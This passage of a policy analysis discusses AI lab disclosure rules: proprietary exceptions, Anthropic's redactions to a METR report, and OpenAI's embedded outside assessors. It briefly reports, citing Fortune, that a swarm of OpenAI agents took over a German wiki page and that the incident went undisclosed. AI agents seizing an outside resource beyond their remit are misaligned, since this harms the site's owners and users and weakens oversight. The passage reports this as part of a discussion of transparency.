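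Exceptions for proprietary information could also leave much of the rule without effect, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest. Companies have a serious reason for such exceptions, since a detailed account of how a lab speeds up its research would help the competitors that regulators might worry about. A regulator could receive the details in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

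Labs' disclosures may also be incomplete. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it.

Outside assessors could catch some omissions. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company. They can talk to employees and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Their stated subjects are model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, so their work may not require them to report how many agents OpenAI runs on its research.
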